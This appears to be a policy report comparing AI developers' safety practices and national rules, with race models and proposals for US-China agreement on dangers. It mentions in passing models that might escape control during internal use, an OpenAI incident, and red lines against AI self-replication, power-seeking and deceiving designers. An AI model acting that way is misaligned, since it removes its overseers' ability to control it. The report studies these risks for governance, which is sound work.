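DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral disclosed no tests for dangerous capabilities in the models that the institute examined. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software, but it did not present the score as part of a risk assessment. Anthropic uses the same benchmark to assess the danger from its models. A shared regime could therefore begin with some tests that companies in both countries already run, and ask the Chinese companies to treat the results as evidence about risk.

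A missing test is less worrying if a model is clearly too weak to be dangerous, but a developer cannot show this without testing the model. Mistral's models and Alibaba's Qwen are among the main foreign bases for national AI projects, and neither developer has published dangerous-capability results. A ministry that builds on either would probably have to do the expensive testing itself or go without it.

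### Outside testers and incident reports

The British AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.7's ability to attack a simulated corporate network. The institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several private organisations also tested GPT-5.5. These tests are useful but fall short of an audit. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence, and almost no company lets an independent body check its internal evaluations.

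The timing of external tests is another weakness. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. Internal use is already risky for a model that might escape control or help attack other systems, as OpenAI's July 2026 incident showed. However, OpenAI was the only one of the nine companies to disclose how its external tests related to internal use.

Anthropic has the clearest procedure for handling incidents. It assesses whether an event is serious and reports it within the time limits in Californian and EU law. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. California law still requires frontier developers, including OpenAI, to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI also regularly publishes reports about people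 who misuse its models.

Companies share some information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had used the agreement, but it did not say which firms had shared information or what it was about. The institute found no sign that xAI or Mistral takes part in any such exchange.

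### What Chinese law requires

The Chinese companies' poor grades result partly from comparing two different systems. American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies follow binding rules and prepare for draft rules that may become binding. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes a fair comparison difficult.

Before a company can offer a model to the public, Chinese law requires it to register its algorithm, carry out a security assessment, label generated content and make the model refuse certain requests. Authorities can fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and can suspend a service. Technical standards are formally voluntary, but regulators use them to judge compliance, so companies have little choice but to follow them.

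However, none of the binding national rules explicitly covers frontier risks such as help with weapons or loss of human control. For instance, the duty to report incidents concerns unlawful content. Guidance and drafts go further. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends that developers regularly test for loss of control, and warns about knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but a later article in the draft requires evaluating only how much a model helps with cyberattacks.

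Chinese regulators can therefore block a release, and companies already go through an assessment process, but that process was designed mainly for harms other than catastrophic risks. If the Chinese government decided to add tests for those risks, it could probably do so faster than the US government could. Until then, the reviewers are right that waiting for government instructions, which one of them called "complete passivity", is a poor safety strategy for a company whose models are improving quickly.

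### Who kept the Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, developers from several regions signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments are voluntary, but outsiders can easily check whether a developer has kept its promise to publish a framework for managing severe risks.

Seven of the nine companies in the index signed, and five of the seven have published a framework. Anthropic and Meta report that they have implemented most of theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still implementing theirs. Z.ai and Mistral have published no framework more than two years after signing. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

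Naver and Samsung of South Korea also signed, as did G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Naver and G42 have since published their own frameworks. None of the four is in the index, so there is no comparable grade for their compliance.

The Seoul commitments show that developers from rival countries with very different politics can agree on a common text. They also show that signing guarantees little when nobody checks compliance. Reviewers graded companies without a framework slightly higher if they had signed, although one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

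### The EU code and the case of xAI

The EU's code of practice is closer to law because the AI Act imposes duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and the code, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of companies with such models at 5 to 15 worldwide.

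Signatories to the code can expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but has to prove that it does so in some other way.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. No Chinese, South Korean or Gulf developer is on the list. Meta publicly declined to sign.

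The companies' later conduct does not match their signatures very well. Meta refused to sign the code but later published a more detailed framework and improved its grade, while Mistral signed and came last. Under the safety chapter, Mistral would have to run state-of-the-art tests on any model with systemic risk and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on their severity. It has published neither tests nor a reporting policy. Either its models fall outside the chapter, or it has shown the EU's AI Office unpublished documents, or it is not doing what it agreed to do.

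xAI is the only company that signed just the safety chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the decision on 31 July 2025, and the Commission's list confirms it. According to Outlook Business (2025), xAI considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. It will still have to meet the Act's requirements on both, since it rejected the code's method of compliance and cannot opt out of the law.

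This is an encouraging precedent for international governance, because an ideological developer accepted foreign rules about dangerous capabilities while rejecting other rules in the same document. Negotiators may therefore get more signatures for safety obligations if they keep them separate from other rules.

The precedent is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, xAI's objections seem to have had little to do with ideology. Any company that trains on copyrighted material has commercial reasons to dislike copyright rules, and Meta, which professes no particular ideology, rejected the entire code. Second, xAI has done little to honour the spirit of the safety chapter. It fell from fourth to seventh place in the index within about half a year, and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It did publish a framework, which Z.ai and Mistral have not. An ideological developer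 will sign safety rules, but xAI's record gives little reason to trust such a commitment without checks.

### Smaller developers and open weights

Most of the code's signatories are too small for the safety chapter to apply to them. They include LINAGORA, a French open-source software company, and Pleias, a French start-up that trains open models. For developers like these, signing mostly means documenting their models and respecting copyright. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they may also commit to the safety chapter voluntarily.

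This is reasonable for a small developer that trains a small model from scratch. It works less well for the many loosely connected developers who download a strong model and fine-tune it, because they have no common organisation that could sign a code.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, compared ten models in six languages, and several of the models came from developers of this kind. The models were from the United States, France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden. Two of the models, Thailand's Typhoon and AI Sweden's Nordic model, were versions of Meta's Llama 3 adapted to local languages. Neither came with documentation of any safety measures. Naver and LG, the two South Korean developers, addressed safety in technical reports, but Chae and colleagues could not tell whether the same measures applied to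 later versions.

The study mainly tested whether national models understand their own countries better. The models answered between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions in each language, mostly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 88 percent of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 72 percent for Naver's HyperClovaX and 45 percent for LG's much smaller Exaone. GPT-4o scored 73 percent on the Thai questions, compared with 46 percent for Typhoon, and 95 percent on the Norwegian ones, compared with 61 percent for the Nordic model. The exception was China, where Alibaba's Qwen beat GPT-4o by 85 to 82 percent.

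Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' answers to questions about local customs, without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well the answers fitted the culture, GPT-4o scored 4.8 in Korean and HyperClovaX 4.3. In Norwegian, GPT-4o scored 5.0 and the Nordic model 1.8.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the national models, because GPT-4o had far more resources behind it than most of them. Among the small models, Exaone did better on Korean questions than Llama, Qwen or Mistral's model, so local training probably helped. But it brought no visible gain for Typhoon on Thai questions or the Nordic model on Norwegian ones. Each scored about one percentage point lower than the version of Llama it was built on, a difference too small to mean much. The ratings are only suggestive, because there were just fifteen raters across six languages.

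Chae and colleagues also found that some locally adapted models were less safe than their base model. A safety rule that relied only on the original developer's tests would miss this, so the developer who fine-tunes a model has to test it again. The models in the study are now old, so the results cannot show how current national models would perform, and these may do better on all counts. The results are still a reason to check a national model's cultural knowledge and safety.

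### Rules in twenty middle powers

Governments could require safety practices that these companies have not adopted voluntarily. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) examined how many do, covering the EU and nineteen countries or territories, from South Korea, Japan and the Emirates to Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. It counted France as a middle power because Mistral's estimated training compute is below 10^26 operations, the threshold at which California's law starts to treat a model as "frontier".

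The researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills that were public by 30 July 2026, and recorded individual provisions rather than whole documents. They looked for duties to assess systemic risks, duties to evaluate models or verify claims about them, prohibitions and ways of detecting breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. They also noted when a full search found nothing. Experts on each jurisdiction then checked the results.

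Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, so they may be a weaker basis for cooperation than they appear. The EU is the only jurisdiction with binding rules in all four areas. Japan and Kenya have general AI policies that touch on all four, but no binding law in any of them. South Africa has no relevant provisions in any area.

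The gap between law and policy papers is clearest in definitions of general-purpose AI, which are less common in binding laws than in non-binding strategies and guidance. Of 101 documents, 42 contain a definition, but only 5 of the 20 binding ones do. A company may therefore find it hard to tell whether a binding rule applies to the model it trains, to a product built on that model, or to both.

The rules on testing have the same weakness. The paper lists 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, but only six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's 2025 AI law. (The paper's abstract contradicts this, stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer.) Ninety of the provisions let organisations assess themselves. Most name a type of test without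 stating what counts as failing, so two governments could require the same type of test and reach opposite conclusions about one model.

Few governments have a working system for incident reports. Of the twenty governments, half have no reporting duty of their own, and only the EU has a binding duty in force that requires model providers to report serious AI incidents. South Korea's only provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, although a draft rule under consultation may change this. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions across the other three areas and none on reporting. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a particular use, 24 forbid a capability, and only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

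Draft bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would fill some of these gaps by imposing duties on AI providers. None has passed, and two Chilean experts told the researchers that they did not expect their country's bill to go further in its present form.

The study's categories come largely from the EU's AI Act and from OECD and G7 documents, so it is unsurprising that the EU does best. The study leaves out defence and national security rules, many of which governments keep secret. It also counts what governments have written and cannot measure what companies do in response. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". If so, counting binding laws understates Japan's influence over its own developers, though probably not over developers in California or Hangzhou, who have less reason to follow a Japanese ministry's guidance.

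Testing institutes have a similar problem. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's institute is among the most experienced, yet it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. If it found that a foreign model could help make a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and the British government but could not order the developer to change the model.

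## How more developers, and more distrust between them, change the risk

A country with strict safety rules can still suffer from a disaster that starts with a developer abroad. How much its own caution helps depends on the kind of risk. Economists who study problems such as disease control have a useful way of classifying these risks.

### Weakest links, sums and best efforts

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not help provide it. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett sorts international public goods by how countries' contributions determine the supply. A weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution. For example, the world could not eradicate smallpox until every country had eliminated it. A summation good, such as cutting greenhouse gases, depends only on the total. A best-shot good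 needs only one country's effort. American researchers developed the polio vaccines for American use, and the rest of the world now uses them too.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies these categories to AI, treating basic safety and monitoring in every country as a weakest-link good, shared assessment standards as one that depends on the sum of efforts, and technical breakthroughs as best-shot goods.

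Among the catastrophic risks, help with a biological weapon is closest to the weakest-link case. A terrorist needs only one sufficiently capable model that will help, so it makes little difference if all the others refuse. Barrett put defence against bioterrorism in the same category in 2006. He expected governments to spend too little on prevention, because each gets only a fraction of the benefit and cannot rely on the others. He expected them to spend more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

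The risk of accidents, such as a model escaping during a test, is more like a sum across developers, because every developer with a sufficiently capable model adds some risk. The risk of attacks on infrastructure depends partly on the most permissive model, since an attacker can choose it, and partly on the number of attackers and tools.

Once someone publishes a method for keeping AI under human control, every developer can use it, so discovering such methods is a best-shot good. Adoption is not, because a published method gives no protection against a developer who ignores it. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that some safety research makes models more capable, which gives governments a reason not to share it with rivals.

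### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that each of n developers has a probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that the failures are independent, so one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that all of them avoid catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent, the total risk is 3.0 percent with three developers and 18.2 percent with twenty, even though the developers are equally careful in both cases.

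Now suppose there are three careful developers with a risk of 0.5 percent each, and a careless one with a risk of 10 percent. The total risk is 11.3 percent. It falls to 10.7 percent if all three careful developers halve their risk, and to 6.4 percent if only the careless one does. Even if the careful developers eliminated their risk entirely, the total would still be 10 percent.

A government might therefore protect its citizens better by helping a careless foreign developer reduce its risk than by tightening the rules for careful domestic ones. This assumes that halving the careless developer's risk is not vastly more expensive than halving a careful one's, and that the careless developer's model is capable enough to cause the catastrophe. The second assumption is doubtful for many national projects. A small translation model, for example, adds practically nothing to the total risk, however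 careless its developers are. A careful developer at the frontier could easily be a greater risk than a careless one far behind it.

### What shared base models change

Failures are not independent when developers build on the same base model, as many national projects do with Llama. Suppose twenty developers fine-tune one base model, and the only possible cause of failure is a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw in that model. Either all twenty fail or none does, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 percent, compared with 18.2 percent if each developer had an independent 1 percent chance of failing.

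The expected number of failures is 0.2 in both cases, but with a shared base they all happen together. A shared base is therefore safer if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. It may be worse if the harm grows with the number of failures, for example if the same flaw disables power grids in twenty countries at once. If failures are independent, the chance of three or more at once is about 0.1 percent.

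Real projects fall somewhere between fully shared and fully independent risk, because fine-tuning a shared base model can add new flaws. If each of twenty developers inherits the same 0.5 percent risk from the base and adds an independent 0.5 percent of its own, the chance of at least one failure is 10.0 percent. The chance that all twenty fail together is still about 0.5 percent.

The safety of the base model therefore matters a great deal. If a careless developer leaves a flaw that carries a 10 percent risk, twenty careful ministries that build on the model will all inherit that risk unless they find the flaw themselves. If the base developer fixes it, only those who install the fix will benefit.

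### A race in which caution costs speed

The calculation so far treats each developer's risk as fixed, but a developer may take fewer precautions if it fears losing to a rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
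- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
- A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The term e is "enmity", which runs from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

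The number µ represents how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, a team can easily overtake a stronger rival by taking more risk.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Take the case where no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is that the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is therefore ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

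s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if µ is at least en. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity. In a larger field each team is less likely to win, so it worries less about what would happen if it did.

The next table applies the formulas from the paper with µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
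|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It will therefore not try to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being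 overtaken, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.2 instead, the same lead allows complete safety.

Adding teams can lower the risk. If µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

All the teams would benefit from a binding agreement on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with a formula for each team's expected payoff, which is proportional to the average safety level. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, each team's expected payoff is 0.25. This would rise to 0.5 if both could commit to complete safety, but either team could then gain by secretly lowering its safety level.

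### How ideology enters as enmity

Ideological distance can affect the model through enmity, e. A developer who thinks a rival's AI would impose a hostile doctrine on the world may regard that outcome as almost as bad as a disaster, while one who would only lose some sales has a much lower e. In the table, increasing the enmity between two uninformed teams from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from zero to 50 percent, with no change in either team's skill.

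But the political differences between chatbots are a poor measure of enmity, because enmity depends on what the people in charge expect to happen if a rival wins. Two Californian companies with nearly identical politics could have high enmity because of money or personal grudges. A religious developer that only wants a chatbot faithful to its doctrine may not care who builds the most powerful AI.

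Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. It is the difference in value between one's own success and a rival's, divided by the difference in value between one's own success and a disaster. Suppose a government values its own success at 10, a rival's at 2 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 8/10, or 0.8. If it then learns that a disaster would be much worse and revalues it at −30, its enmity falls to 8/40, or 0.2, even though it still values the rival's success at 2. If two uninformed teams both make this change, the risk falls from 37.5 percent to zero when µ is 1. Governments with irreconcilable values could therefore become more careful if they came to fear the same disaster.

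This mechanism fails for a developer that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this case, in which enmity is above 1. They also give every pair of teams the same enmity, although allied governments presumably mind each other's success much less than a rival's. They suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes a similar term, a "rivalry coefficient", in its formula for national security. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus the coefficient times its opponent's capability. By this measure, a country that pauses alone always loses security, and the paper concludes that rivals will cut safety work as far as they can. However, it is unsurprising that neither country tries to prevent a disaster that would hurt both, because the formula leaves out the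 harm from such a disaster.

### What later models change

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race over many rounds, in which teams earn money from intermediate products. An unsafe team can lose that income before the race ends if its conduct is discovered.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a constant rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but the firms can sustain "pacing", in which they advance no faster than safety knowledge. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria,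 so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Distrust alone can keep two firms in a race that neither wants. In one of the paper's numerical examples from this range, a firm with a small lead has future profits worth 0.3396 per unit of its current profit if it slows down while its rival races, and 0.3448 if it races too. By the paper's formula, two equally advanced firms would each get 0.40 if both kept to the slower pace forever.

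In this model, greater commercial rivalry can make restraint easier, because firms gain little from racing together when each firm's progress mostly cancels out the other's. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress, where 1 is a firm's top speed. If the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, pacing is an equilibrium when the risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β). With g at 0.5 and α at 2, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers this threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, although racing may remain an equilibrium too.

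Information also has a different effect. When firms can hide a new model until they deploy it, a firm that breaks the pace can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so in the intermediate range pacing works only if the delay is short enough. The 2013 finding that information is dangerous concerns information with a different use. Armstrong's teams learn how close the competition is and can respond only by choosing how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has broken the pace and can retaliate. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), reviewing earlier models, also reports that publishing capabilities reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners nearly guarantees victory.

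Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be worse than any defeat. They find four possible situations:

- In "Safe Harmony", the cost of catastrophe is so high that both states pause.
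- In "Preemption", both race because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In "Trust", both would prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to pause.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The preprint also assumes only two players, on the grounds that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. If more countries catch up, a pause by only two may not be enough.

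A little experimental evidence supports the idea that developers who fall behind are tempted to neglect safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race, as well as to the opponent's behaviour and the first round. But these findings came from exploratory analysis, and the players' risks were private, so nobody faced a disaster that would hurt everyone.

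Most of these race models assume that the danger comes from the winner or the most advanced firm. This matters for small national developers because it means a laggard can make the leader less careful but cannot cause the disaster itself. In the earlier calculation, any capable developer could cause it. If strong open-weight models are already dangerous, the race models leave out much of the risk from having many developers.

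### The case for having several developers

A world with only one advanced AI developer would have no race, but whoever controlled that developer would have enormous power. When the June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off two models, users could still turn to other suppliers.

This argument holds only if the alternatives are good enough to matter and answer to different governments. The US government could give Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI the same order. Mistral or a South Korean developer would add more protection than a fourth American company if its models were close enough to the frontier.

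Several developers can also catch each other's mistakes. Suppose each developer's tests miss a dangerous flaw 30 percent of the time. If three developers test the same model independently, all three miss the flaw only 2.7 percent of the time. Now suppose half of that 30 percent comes from a blind spot they share, perhaps because their testing tools use the same base model. All three will then miss it about 15.5 percent of the time. The benefit therefore depends on developers being really independent, having access to each other's models and being willing to report what they find.

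Comparing models can help people notice hidden loyalties even without formal cooperation. Researchers measured the political slants of Chinese and American models partly by asking them the same questions. If everyone used a single model, a hidden loyalty would be harder to notice because there would be no other model to compare it with.

More teams may also make a safety breakthrough more likely. If each team has an independent 5 percent chance of finding an important method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14.3 percent with three teams and 64.2 percent with twenty. But this assumes that the extra teams bring extra researchers and money. Splitting an existing laboratory into twenty would probably lower each team's chance. A discovery also helps few people if the team that makes it keeps it secret.

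Relying on one model for everything creates a single point of failure, and using twenty models with the same base does not solve that problem. The benefit of adding testers also shrinks quickly. In the example with independent tests, going from one tester to three reduces missed flaws from 30 to 2.7 percent, so seventeen more can remove at most another 2.7 percentage points. Each additional developer of dangerous models, however, adds its own accident risk. This favours several independent developers at the frontier over as many as possible.

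### Whether talk of a race makes the race worse

Some critics think that describing AI development as a race causes much of the neglect of safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the claim, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country must give up safety rules to beat its rivals. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Supporters had warned that America would otherwise lose to China. In a submission to the US government that year, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

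Abiri argues that the claim fails even if only national security matters. He writes that deregulation does not give a country a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that a country without safeguards is more exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons. If each country deregulates because the other might, both become less safe.

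The argument that short leads make racing pointless for a country depends on capabilities continuing to spread quickly, and the latest measurement of the gap, from early 2025, is weak evidence of its size now. A small gap could also make racing more tempting, because in the models of Armstrong and Roussel, rivals that are nearly level take the greatest risks. Abiri's evidence that rules help innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to the effects of a months-long delay for safety testing.

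The race models are compatible with the critics' claim, because enmity depends on what people believe. If a politician persuades the public that a rival's success would be a calamity, e rises and the model predicts that the politician's side will be less cautious. The critics' causal claim holds only if developers would be noticeably more careful without such talk. This is plausible for governments, which have used the threat from China to argue against regulation, but less so for companies, which would still compete for customers and investors if nobody talked about a race.

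Talk of competition can also lead to calls for restraint. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Musk had founded xAI in opposition to OpenAI's values, yet he endorsed the same general aim as Altman. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. The endorsements also required little of the companies, so they are poor evidence of what any of them would do if it had to slow down first.

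## Agreeing on dangers and warning of incidents despite different values

Two governments that fear each other's success may still fear the same disaster, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this shared fear makes both more careful. To build on this, some experts in China and the United States propose that the two governments agree on a short list of dangers and leave disputes about speech, politics and industrial policy for later.

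The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Chinese expert who would limit official talks to a few high-risk subjects: cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure, AI in nuclear command, and ways to report incidents and give early warning. She does not want "security" to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

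Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has made the historical case for such a list. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war while opposing each other on much else, and that no country today wants AI to take over. His remarks appear in 陈 (2026), *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

Safety talks are harder to separate from technological competition than supporters of the separation suggest. An obvious source of help with a pathogen is an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Any serious conversation about biological weapons will therefore turn to Chinese industrial policy fairly soon, even if that policy isn't on the agenda. American chip controls raise the same problem, since officials defend them on security grounds.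 Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* describes a debate in Washington last spring about whether officials could discuss safety with China separately from the contest for technological leadership.

### Three candidate dangers

Scientists agreed on a list of AI dangers before governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings between leading Western and Chinese researchers. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others signed a statement proposing five "red lines" for AI. Under these, an AI system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its designers about any of this. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red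 Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. By late November 2026 the United States and China had announced nothing this specific.

The most prominent Chinese warnings concern loss of control. In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping asked countries to set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to keep AI "always under human control", according to CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* also quotes him on the need to "forestall loss of control". In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan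 considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers take the article as the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named uncontrollable AI agents as a possible subject for talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. An agent here is a model that carries out tasks on a computer or online with little supervision.

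Both governments can fear losing control of AI without agreeing on how likely it is. To jacquesthibs, Chinese AI companies now seem to take human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond it. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". A red line against self-improvement without human approval might not stop either company, because a manager could approve it.

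Biological and cyber weapons in private hands are a second candidate for agreement. Bessent also listed the spread of such capabilities to non-state actors, and the chair of the Shanghai conference called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists and extremists. AI Safety in China describes a report from China's World Internet Conference, which the country's main AI regulator organises. The report covers cyberattacks, loss of control, and misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and missile weapons. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led it, and around 40 experts contributed.

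But the two governments blame different models for this danger. After the November summit, Bessent claimed that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, which he called predominantly Chinese, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). This is odd, given what OpenAI's own agents did in 2026. MacCarthy makes the practical suggestion that the governments exchange methods of red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model do harm) for biological and chemical weapons. He points out that Washington and Moscow worked together on ways to verify arms control. But a good method of extracting dangerous answers from a model would also help people who want those answers, so the governments would probably have to start with general methods.

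The firmest agreement concerns nuclear command. In Lima in November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, neither gave up anything his military wanted. The statement also cost no company any money. It covers only the decision to launch, and an AI system that misreads radar data could still mislead the human who makes that decision.

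### What "safety" means in Beijing and Washington

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Xi's national security doctrine treats "political security", including the Communist Party's hold on power, as the foundation of all other kinds. A Chinese official who promises safe AI may therefore mean a model that will not help anyone build a bomb, a chatbot that will not discuss Tiananmen, or both. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. Chinese officials have long used "secure and controllable" to describe technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and the term "human control" does not specify which humans should have control.

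In Washington, the word "safety" is a problem because it sounds like regulation. President Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The international network of government testing institutes has dropped "safety" from its name because the word had become awkward.

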